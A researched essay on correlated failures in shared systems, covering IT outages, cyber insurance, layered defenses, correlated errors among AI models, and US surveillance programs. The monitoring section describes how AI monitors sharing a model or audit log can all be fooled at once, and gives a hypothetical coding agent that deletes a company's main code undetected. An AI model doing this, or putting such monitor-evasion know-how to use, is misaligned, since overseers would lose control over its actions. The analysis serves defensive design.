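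The connection to AI is less certain than the connection to PHP. While the network was still recovering, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was unknown whether a person or an AI had found the flaw. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks had also connected outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI, but JPMorgan's public explanation mentioned only a software bug.

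The cluster may partly reflect which outages got attention. On a normal workday in July 2024, about 300 of the 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, and about 18% of those called it critical. That is more than fifty critical interruptions a day, most of which never make the national news. But a week that includes the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years is still unusual.

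Organizations with no provider in common can also have outages around the same time because of a shared cause. An urgent warning about PHP, for example, gives thousands of organizations a reason to change their systems in the same few weeks, and some of those changes will go wrong.

In *Outage Chaos*, a post for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mir (2026) blames the outages on dependence on a few cloud monopolies. Mir proposes antitrust enforcement and rules that make competing services work together. This explanation fits the Microsoft outage better than those at the aviation agency and the NSA, whose own networks failed, and breaking up cloud companies wouldn't have prevented the grounding of flights.

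### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an outage that costs $1 million. Claims average $100 million a year, and if the outages are independent, they will almost never exceed $130 million. The insurer can charge each company a little over $10,000 a year.

Now suppose the companies share one provider, which fails one year in a hundred and takes them all down. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion when the provider fails. It must be able to pay that $10 billion at any time. If keeping that much money available costs 5% a year, the insurer needs about $500 million a year on top of the average claims, and each company's premium rises to about $60,000. Few companies would pay that to cover a 1% chance of losing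 $1 million.

Insurers coped with the CrowdStrike outage mainly because their customers bore most of the damage. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, because large companies agree to bear the first part of any loss and buy policies with low limits. Other estimates of insured losses ran from $300 million to $1.5 billion. A loss at the upper figure, which came from the risk analysts CyberCube, could be the worst single loss in twenty years of cyber insurance, according to CIO Dive.

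Customers can't easily recover their losses from the provider. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. A provider with such a cap has much less reason to prevent rare disasters than its customers do. Geer and colleagues had wanted the cost of such failures to fall on any dominant supplier that locks in its customers.

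Parametrix advises insurers to spread their customers across industries that depend on different suppliers. Health-care companies, for example, suffered badly from CrowdStrike's failure but are less exposed to outages at the big cloud providers. This works only if insurers know which suppliers each customer uses, including the suppliers' own suppliers.

Spreading the risk also does little against an attack that hits every industry. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers are therefore least willing to cover the most damaging shared failures.

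### Do shared defenses prevent more harm than they cause?

The CrowdStrike outage should be weighed against the attacks that shared products stop. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a hospital forced onto backup procedures by a successful attack stays on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million.

The outages that Tully and colleagues timed at health-care organizations lasted a median of 5.1 hours. If all 759 hospitals had been down that long, they would have lost about 160 hospital-days, roughly the time lost to seven successful attacks. Even a two-day outage at all of them would equal only about 63 attacks. A product that protects many hospitals could plausibly prevent that many attacks over several years. But 759 hospitals failing on one day can do more harm than the same number of lost days spread over years, because nearby hospitals may be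 unable to take each other's patients.

The Fortune 500's losses give a similar result. At $10 million per attack, $5.4 billion equals the losses from 540 attacks, or about one for every 44 CrowdStrike customers. If the worldwide loss was twice as high, CrowdStrike would have to prevent one attack for every 22 customers to offset it. That still seems achievable for a product that customers keep for years.

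These comparisons overstate CrowdStrike's benefit, however, because its customers would otherwise have bought another security product. Companies that used rival products were also protected on July 19, and their computers kept working. CrowdStrike's scale helped only against attacks that it stopped and a smaller rival would have missed, and nobody has published a count of those. Insurers could estimate the number by comparing claims from customers of different security products, as they have for email services.

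Fast shared updates have a stronger record, because the harm from going without them is easier to see. Geer and colleagues noted that the flaw the Slammer worm exploited had been fixed six months before the worm struck. WannaCry and NotPetya also exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Some of the organizations that wait are being careful, since a patch could break an essential system, and the NSA's outage shows that this worry is reasonable.

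Those worms give both sides of the argument some support. They could spread so far because so many computers ran Windows, but for the same reason a single fix from Microsoft could have protected nearly all of them.

Better data would help measure the harm from accidental failures. Tully and colleagues knew of no organization, public or private, that could monitor America's health-care systems in close to real time, so they had to infer the outages from outside. But better data would not show how bad a deliberate failure could be. On July 19, 2024, technicians could restore the computers by deleting one file. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have erased the disks, and the 2024 losses give little idea of how much damage that would do.

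## Do extra layers of defense help when they share data or a model?

An organization that doesn't want to depend on one security product can use defense in depth, which means layering protections so that an attacker must defeat each of them. A bank, for example, might check new accounts for signs of fraud, score every payment for fraud risk, and have staff review the largest payments.

The psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents, compared layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move as equipment ages and staff change. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Extra slices help only if their holes are in different places, so they add no protection when one cause makes the same hole in every slice.

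### When misses have a shared cause

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, two layers let through 1% and three let through 0.1%.

Reliability engineers correct this figure with the beta-factor model, which the American engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear plants. It assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, β, has a cause that disables all the similar components at once. If each of n layers misses a share q of attacks, the share that gets past all of them is about

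βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The first term covers shared misses, and the second covers independent misses that coincide. With three layers, each missing 10% of attacks, and β at 10%, shared misses let through 1% of attacks and coincidences let through 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate for fully independent layers, even though 90% of each layer's misses are independent of the others.

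| Layers | Attacks that get through if β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

Adding layers cannot bring the total below βq. With β at 10%, a fourth layer lowers the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving β and keeping three layers would lower it to 0.59%.

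The model treats failures as random, which suits pumps and valves better than security. If 1% of past attacks got past every layer through one shared hole, an attacker who finds that hole will use it every time, and nearly all of their attempts will succeed until someone closes it. Likewise, a method that defeats one copy of an AI detector defeats every layer that uses the same detector.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any component, because some attacks are hard for every layer to detect. Suppose 80% of attacks are ordinary and each layer misses 1% of them, while 20% are hard and each layer misses 46% of them. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but three layers with no shared components still let through about 1.9%, nearly all of them hard ones.

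*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a general formula for the share of cases that escape both of two checks. It is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much the two tend to miss the same cases. In this example the product is 1% and the covariance is 3.2%, so both layers together miss 4.2%.

The covariance can also be negative, which makes two layers better than independent ones. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. One layer misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second, and the other misses 19% of the first and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% on average, but together they miss only 0.19%. A company can therefore gain more from a layer that catches the kinds of attack its existing layer often misses than from the layer with the best overall score.

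### Averaging many monitors

An AI monitor often produces a score instead of a yes or no, and an organization can average several monitors' scores to reduce their errors. Let s² be the variance of each monitor's error, which measures how widely the errors scatter. Let r be the correlation between any two monitors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average of N monitors has variance

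s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Averaging N monitors divides the variance from their unrelated errors by N but doesn't reduce the variance from the errors they share. If the correlation r between monitors' errors is 0.2, averaging ten monitors cuts the variance to 28% of a single monitor's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 21%. Adding more monitors can never bring it below 20%. In general, the limit is r·s², where s² is the variance of a single monitor's error.

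Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this formula to groups of AI monitors that share a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which developers build more specific ones. Shared data has the same effect as a shared model. In one of their examples, five monitors read the same audit log, so an intruder who falsifies the log misleads all five.

Monitors can also share a gap in what they measure. Nagaraj and Lee describe an AI coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations, such as deletions, but don't record what the agent is deleting. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the company's main code at the same rate, an additional monitor can detect the switch only if it records what is being deleted.

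An intruder might also take over a monitor and use its reports to push the average score as far as they like. The median, or middle score, stays reliable as long as fewer than half the monitors are compromised, but its variance is about 57% higher than the average's when no monitor is compromised. The median gives little protection if a flaw in the shared model lets the intruder take over every monitor.

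Nagaraj and Lee also analyze how attackers choose between a shared model and a single organization. They assume the gain from attacking the shared model grows with the number of organizations that use it, while the cost of the attack stays the same. Suppose an attack on the model costs $40 million, including the risk of punishment, and brings in $1 million per organization that uses it. An attack on a separate organization costs $1 million and brings in $3 million. The attacker nets more by attacking the shared model once more than 42 organizations use it.

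In the paper's example, an attacker who wants money switches to attacking the shared model once it has 36 users, while one who mainly wants disruption switches at five. Most attackers want money, so past incidents come largely from people with reason to leave a widely used model alone. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that these incidents are a poor guide to the worst case.

Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative, so these thresholds are not estimates. As with merged data stores, the result also depends on how the cost of an attack grows. In the dollar example, if each new customer raised that cost by $1 million, the shared model would never become the better target.

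Adding monitors can also push attackers toward channels the monitors don't cover. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that can be monitored and one that can't. As the defender spends more on detection, harm through the unmonitored channel rises from 0.15 to 0.40 units, but by the same formulas total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40 units. Detection is therefore still worthwhile unless harm through the unmonitored channel is much harder to repair.

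### Programs written by separate people

The best-known test of whether separately built systems fail independently comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson published the test in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

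Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imaginary missile defense that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the 1,255 cases, eight programs failed.

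All the shared failures in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. The causes included gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

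The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails.

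Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages, for 69 configurations. Each produced one program from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests.

On the million cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

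Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with every possible trio of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed.

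One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting easily removes its errors. Most of the trios that failed did so about 419 times each, probably because at least two of their members had made the same mistake. Voting helped, but the average trio still failed 131 times in a million cases, about 400 times as often as the 0.3 failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

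Choosing better programs would have helped more than choosing different ones. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed. But these results come from one specification, which was published, so the models may have seen it in training.

### Do better AI models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

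Two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, so switching companies removes little of the overlap. More accurate models agreed more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection. A bank that bought one to check the other would have caught almost none of the errors they shared, and could not have known this from public information.

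Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit, but the result still matters for fraud defense because an honest customer wrongly flagged by one bank's model may be flagged at every other bank too.

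Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much models agree beyond what chance would produce given each model's accuracy. They found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One grader from the developer Qwen marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model, from Meta, 67% of the time, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. A model that checks another model's work is therefore likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

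Fewer attacks can get through even as models' errors become more similar. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of attacks and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Together they miss about 8.8%. Two newer models that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, together miss about 3.1%. The newer pair is safer, but its second model catches only 38% of the attacks the first one misses, compared with 56% for the older pair. Some of the measured similarity may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, which can make two models that both answer correctly seem to share an error.

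Other experiments estimated how many independent models a panel is equivalent to. By the variance formula, N models whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, and never more than 1/r. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to nine models that labeled pairs of texts. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

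*SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for 21 model setups that judged product descriptions for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for ten models that chose the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

| Study | Models in the panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent models |
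|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth about 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones. None of these panels was looking for attacks, and the correlation varies so much between tasks that a security team would have to measure its own.

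The overlap can grow if the layers see each other's results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, which creates a false consensus. People can reinforce errors too because, as Ghanem points out, a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check.

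### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. The paper discusses proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and gives three reasons for caution. An added safeguard can itself cause a disaster that disables the others, for example if a new guard is a thief. People work less carefully when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. And an organization that feels safer may take more risks.

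Sagan's earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes a safeguard that could have triggered a false alarm of nuclear war. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the base fell silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If they had, the base and the bomber meant to check on it would have disappeared together, as they would in a Soviet attack.

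The Challenger disaster shows how a backup can encourage risk. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. Engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the seals, but the manufacturer's managers approved the launch, partly because they expected the second seal to hold if the first failed. The cold affected both, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

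Security software poses the first of Sagan's hazards, because every added product needs access to the network and an attacker may get in through it, as happened with SolarWinds. Suppose an organization has a 10% chance per year of a serious attack, each layer independently misses 10% of attacks, and each layer has a 0.1% chance per year of giving an intruder a way in. The yearly risk is then about 1.1% with one layer, 0.3% with two, 0.31% with three and 0.4% with four, because the third and fourth layers each add more risk than they remove.

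Carelessness alone is less likely to cancel the benefit. If three layers have a β of 10%, each would have to miss about 43% of attacks before the three together did worse than one careful layer that misses 10%. Sagan's third mechanism is harder to put a limit on, because an organization that feels protected may connect more systems or store more data, and then face more attacks or lose more in each one.

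### How much partial independence is worth

Still, layers don't have to be independent to be worth having. In the beta-factor table, when β is 10%, a second layer cuts the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 1.8%. Even if half of all misses have a shared cause, the second layer nearly halves the share that gets through. In both cases, most of the gain comes from the second layer, and a sixth or seventh adds almost nothing.

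The correlations measured in *SynthAVE* give a rough idea of how much it helps to use different AI models. The average error correlation was 0.53 for setups that used the same family of models and 0.34 for setups that used different families. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times the correlation.

| Second layer | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
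| Identical copy of the first | 10% |
| Different setup, same model family | 5.8% |
| Different model family | 4.1% |
| Fully independent | 1% |

A second layer that uses a model from another family removes well over half of the first layer's misses, which could easily justify its price, but it leaves four times as many misses as an independent layer would. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its 21 members, although it was equivalent to fewer than three independent members.

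A layer that isn't a learned model may come closer to being independent. Ghanem argues that fixed-rule analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't share the blind spots of AI models, at least for the kinds of flaw they cover. India's proposed one-hour delay on larger transfers is one such layer, because it uses no model. Nagaraj and Lee also favor such delays, because a monitor can't stop an irreversible payment once it has gone through. Talking a victim into skipping the delay takes a different method from fooling a model.

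When any one layer can block a payment, different layers wrongly block more honest payments than identical ones, because their false alarms differ. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of honest payments, three identical layers together block 1% and three independent ones block about 3%. Requiring two layers to flag a payment before blocking it would reduce the false alarms but let more fraud through.

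Some systems stop when their checks disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if the results differed. That works well for trains because stopping is usually safe. But stopping payments is itself harmful, as Thailand's frozen accounts showed.

A bank can estimate how independent its layers are by running the same set of known frauds through each one. If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 frauds and their misses are independent, about 10 frauds should get past both. If 40 do, the layers together miss four times as many frauds as independent layers would. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for AI systems that write code and the systems that check it, and notes that nobody has measured how often models that build, defend and attack software all fail together.

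Tests like this can expose a large overlap but can't rule out a small one. Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft software and other systems that must almost never fail, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Even if no fraud in a test gets past both layers, the bank needs about three million test frauds to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million would get past both. The test set also contains only methods that someone has already caught, and the attacker is looking for one that hasn't been caught.

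## How much security have large surveillance programs delivered?

A government that searches phone or internet records for terrorists has few past plots to test its methods on, whereas a bank can test a fraud model on thousands of known frauds. Plotters are also a far smaller share of the people a government watches than fraudsters are of the people a bank monitors. This makes it hard both to find plotters and to tell whether a program finds them.

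### Searching a large population for a few people

Suppose 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 2,970 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, so a flagged person has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plotter. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones because the target is rare.

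If each check took ten hours, checking everyone flagged would occupy about 15,000 investigators for a year, more than the FBI's roughly 13,000 special agents. The detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent people if half the people it flagged were to be plotters.

A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, because only 30,000 innocent people would then set off both. But the two detectors would probably flag many of the same people, such as those who travel often or send money abroad. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.4, close to that found in some panels of AI models, about 1.2 million innocent people would still set off both.

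Investigators can avoid most of this problem by starting with people they already suspect. Suppose they know 100 of the plotters, and each has 200 contacts. Another 1,000 plotters are among those contacts, and the remaining 1,900 are among the contacts' contacts. The table shows the results of applying the same detector to each group.

| Who is searched | People | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
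|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 million | 2,970 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| Contacts of known plotters | 20,000 | 990 | 190 | 84% |
| Contacts of those contacts | 4 million | 1,881 | 40,000 | 4.5% |

Following links from suspects works well for one step and then quickly gets worse. It also can't find a plotter who has no connection to a suspect, though a search of the whole population might.

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued that terrorist attacks are too rare and too varied for a model to learn a reliable pattern, whereas card companies see enough fraud to learn what it looks like. They thought investigators could have found many of the September 11 hijackers by following links, such as shared addresses, from two men the CIA already knew about.

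### The American phone-records program

After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began collecting records of nearly all phone calls in the United States. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA kept them for five years. Analysts could look up a number only if they reasonably suspected a link to terrorism, and could then trace its contacts up to three steps away.

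This program did follow links from suspects, but three steps can reach a very large number of phone numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programs, worked through an example in which every phone has 75 contacts. One suspect's number would then lead to more than 420,000 others, and the roughly 300 numbers that analysts looked up in 2012 would lead to more than 120 million.

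The board's five members had security clearances and received classified briefings, including on cases the agencies had chosen as successes. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board said it knew of no threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. It mostly gave the FBI leads that the bureau was already getting by other means, or reassurance that a foreign plot had no American connection. In its first recommendation, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2014), the board wrote that the program "lacks a viable legal foundation".

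Two of the five members dissented from parts of the report. One, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the program should be changed rather than closed and disagreed with the analysis of its effectiveness, according to Rappler. But a month earlier, a separate panel appointed by President Obama had reached a view similar to the majority's, finding that the records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could readily have got them with ordinary court orders.

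Supporters often argued that the program would have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers, who had called a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the main failure was that agencies didn't share what they already knew. This somewhat supports pooling data, since each agency held pieces that the others needed, but not collecting everyone's call records.

### What became of the 54 plots

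After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's phone records program in 2013, officials said the agency's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The figure covered both that program and a separate one that collects the communications of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said in June that 42 of the 54 cases were disrupted plots and the other 12 involved support for terrorists, such as money. In October, questioned by Senator Patrick Leahy, he agreed that the cases weren't all plots and that only 13 had some connection to the United States. Of the 54 cases, phone records had contributed to 12 and Section 702 surveillance to more than 90%.

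The strongest evidence that collecting phone records helped was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The NSA gave the FBI his number in 2007. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified file ruled that the collection was illegal. It added that any public statements by officials suggesting the records were important to the case didn't match the file.

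*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), a report by Peter Bergen and three colleagues for the think tank New America, examined how investigators first came across 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since 2001. Bulk collection of phone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, and surveillance under Section 702 in 4.4%. NSA surveillance under an unknown authority started another 1.3%. Informants and tips from families or communities started far more.

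Bergen and colleagues had only court records and news reports, and couldn't tell how just over a quarter of the cases began. If all of those had started with the NSA, its share of the cases would be about 35%. The study also left out plots that foreign police stopped abroad, where Section 702 has had most of its reported successes.

### A smaller program with the same problem

In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records and left them with the phone companies. With a court's approval, the NSA could ask the companies for records of a suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. The NSA no longer held a central store of everyone's call records, but in 2018 it still received about 434 million records, including duplicates, for 11 targets. That year it also deleted the records it had collected, because companies had sent some it had no right to receive.

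The program cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and produced 15 intelligence reports. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the FBI got unique information from only two of them. One led the bureau to vet someone and take no further action, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report, the NSA suspended the program in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and compliance problems. Congress let the program's legal authority expire the next year.

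Such programs could be worth their cost if they reduce the risk of rare, catastrophic attacks. If another attack on the scale of September 11 would cost $100 billion, a $100 million program breaks even by lowering the chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points. But the same money would pay for about 400 agents for a year at $250,000 each. An official would need to know which does more to prevent an attack, and collecting phone records mostly duplicated work the FBI was already doing.

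### Section 702

Section 702 has a better record. It lets the government require American companies to hand over the communications of specific foreigners abroad. Agencies had about 350,000 such targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and can search the stored messages for an American's name or phone number without a warrant.

The board reviewed the Section 702 program in 2014 with the same kind of access and came to the opposite conclusion. In about 30 of the roughly 50 counterterrorism cases it examined, the program had first revealed an unknown suspect or plot. Most began with surveillance of a particular foreigner the government had reason to suspect, which fits the arithmetic above.

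The best-known plot that surveillance helped stop is Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was watching an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to it for help with explosives. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the attack might have succeeded without that interception. Reporters later found that the address had come from an earlier British investigation, so ordinary police work and surveillance both deserve some credit.

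In 2023 the board again judged the program valuable but split over searches for Americans' communications. Its three Democratic members wanted agencies to get a court's approval before reading them, and Biden administration officials warned that this could delay fast-moving investigations, according to Tucker. The majority said the agencies had not shown that these searches had "nearly as significant value" as the program overall, in a passage quoted by the advocacy group ARI.

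### The 2026 evaluation

In the newest official evaluation, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), published in April, PCLOB staff concluded that the country is safer with the program than without it. Their examples include a planned attack on a concert in Europe, hostages whom diplomats brought home, and a Chinese attempt to hack an American transportation hub.

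They also reported that 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief, a daily intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA in 2025, up from 59% in 2024. CIA director John Ratcliffe credited the program with 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons and 90% of its successful interdictions of synthetic drugs.

These percentages are hard to interpret. An article in the Daily Brief counts toward the total whether the intercepted message was its main point or a minor detail. Ratcliffe gave the drug figure in March 2025, a month after the surveillance court ruled on the first certification aimed at drug trafficking. The agencies have only recently begun to use that certification, so most of the successes presumably came from surveillance of targets chosen for other reasons. The total number of shipments is also undisclosed, so the 90% figure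 doesn't show how many were involved.

The staff got briefings and classified documents from the agencies, which also supplied most of the published examples. The board lacked a quorum to vote on the report because President Trump had removed three members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who had dissented in 2023. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), critics say that a one-member board isn't independent. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the report a solo publication by Williams. A board spokesperson replied that it was a professional staff report under rules the full board adopted in 2024. Supporters of renewal welcomed the findings, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes them as a strong case for keeping the law.

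The staff and the 2023 majority disagreed most about searches for Americans. By the official count, the FBI ran 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and fewer than half as many, 57,094, the next year. The number dropped to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The staff credited reforms with deterring unnecessary searches, but worried that agents now avoid useful ones because of the added paperwork and the risk that a mistake could hurt their careers.

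FBI searches fell 95% in two years, which is a rough test of how much they matter. If most of them had been important, the FBI should have missed more plots afterward, but nobody has publicly identified any. However, plots are rare, and agents probably gave up the least promising searches first.

The official count is also incomplete. An FBI system let agents filter stored messages by the people who had been in contact with a target, and the bureau didn't record this as searching. The Justice Department noticed in 2024. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, said in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) that most of these searches would probably have followed the rules, but acknowledged that nobody has the data. The agencies' fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports 98.9% compliance, but that figure covers only searches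 the FBI had identified as searches and the Justice Department had reviewed. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that such figures can't be taken at face value.

In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to similar filtering tools at other agencies, according to The American Prospect (2026). The government plans to appeal. In a separate criminal case, a federal district court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for such searches (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*).

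### Searching the data with AI

AI could make false alarms cheaper to check. An AI agent might review each of 3 million flagged people for a few dollars instead of ten hours of an investigator's time. To reduce the false alarms to 3,000, about the number of plotters, it would have to clear 99.9% of the innocent people the first detector flagged.

Nobody can easily verify that a surveillance program has prevented attacks. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) points out that if a model flags someone who never attacks, the model may have been wrong or something else may have stopped the attack. A bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but an intelligence agency may never find out who would have become a terrorist.

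The law review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that intelligence agencies have probably used AI tools on Section 702 data for at least a few years. The NSA and the CIA recently got approval for new automated tools, but the government has redacted the details. The note suggests the tools work like a search engine that uses a language model to match documents by meaning.

Such a tool could make searches for Americans even harder to count. The current rules apply when an analyst types in an American's name, number or email address. As Just Security explains, someone could instead ask a language model who is organizing a protest and get an American's name without entering it, which an audit of typed search terms would miss.

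Congress hasn't set rules for AI in this program, and any analysis by the surveillance court remains classified. Senator Adam Schiff's bill *S. 4402* (2026), introduced in April, would require a report on every AI system with access to raw surveillance data, covering how agencies test each system before adopting it and monitor it afterward. Nobody has published an evaluation of whether AI finds more real threats in this data, so the claims on both sides are still predictions.

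### Britain's review of bulk powers

In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined surveillance that is much closer to searching a whole population. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* covered mass interception of communications, collection of phone and internet records, hacking of many devices at once, and the use of large databases about people who are mostly of no interest to intelligence agencies.

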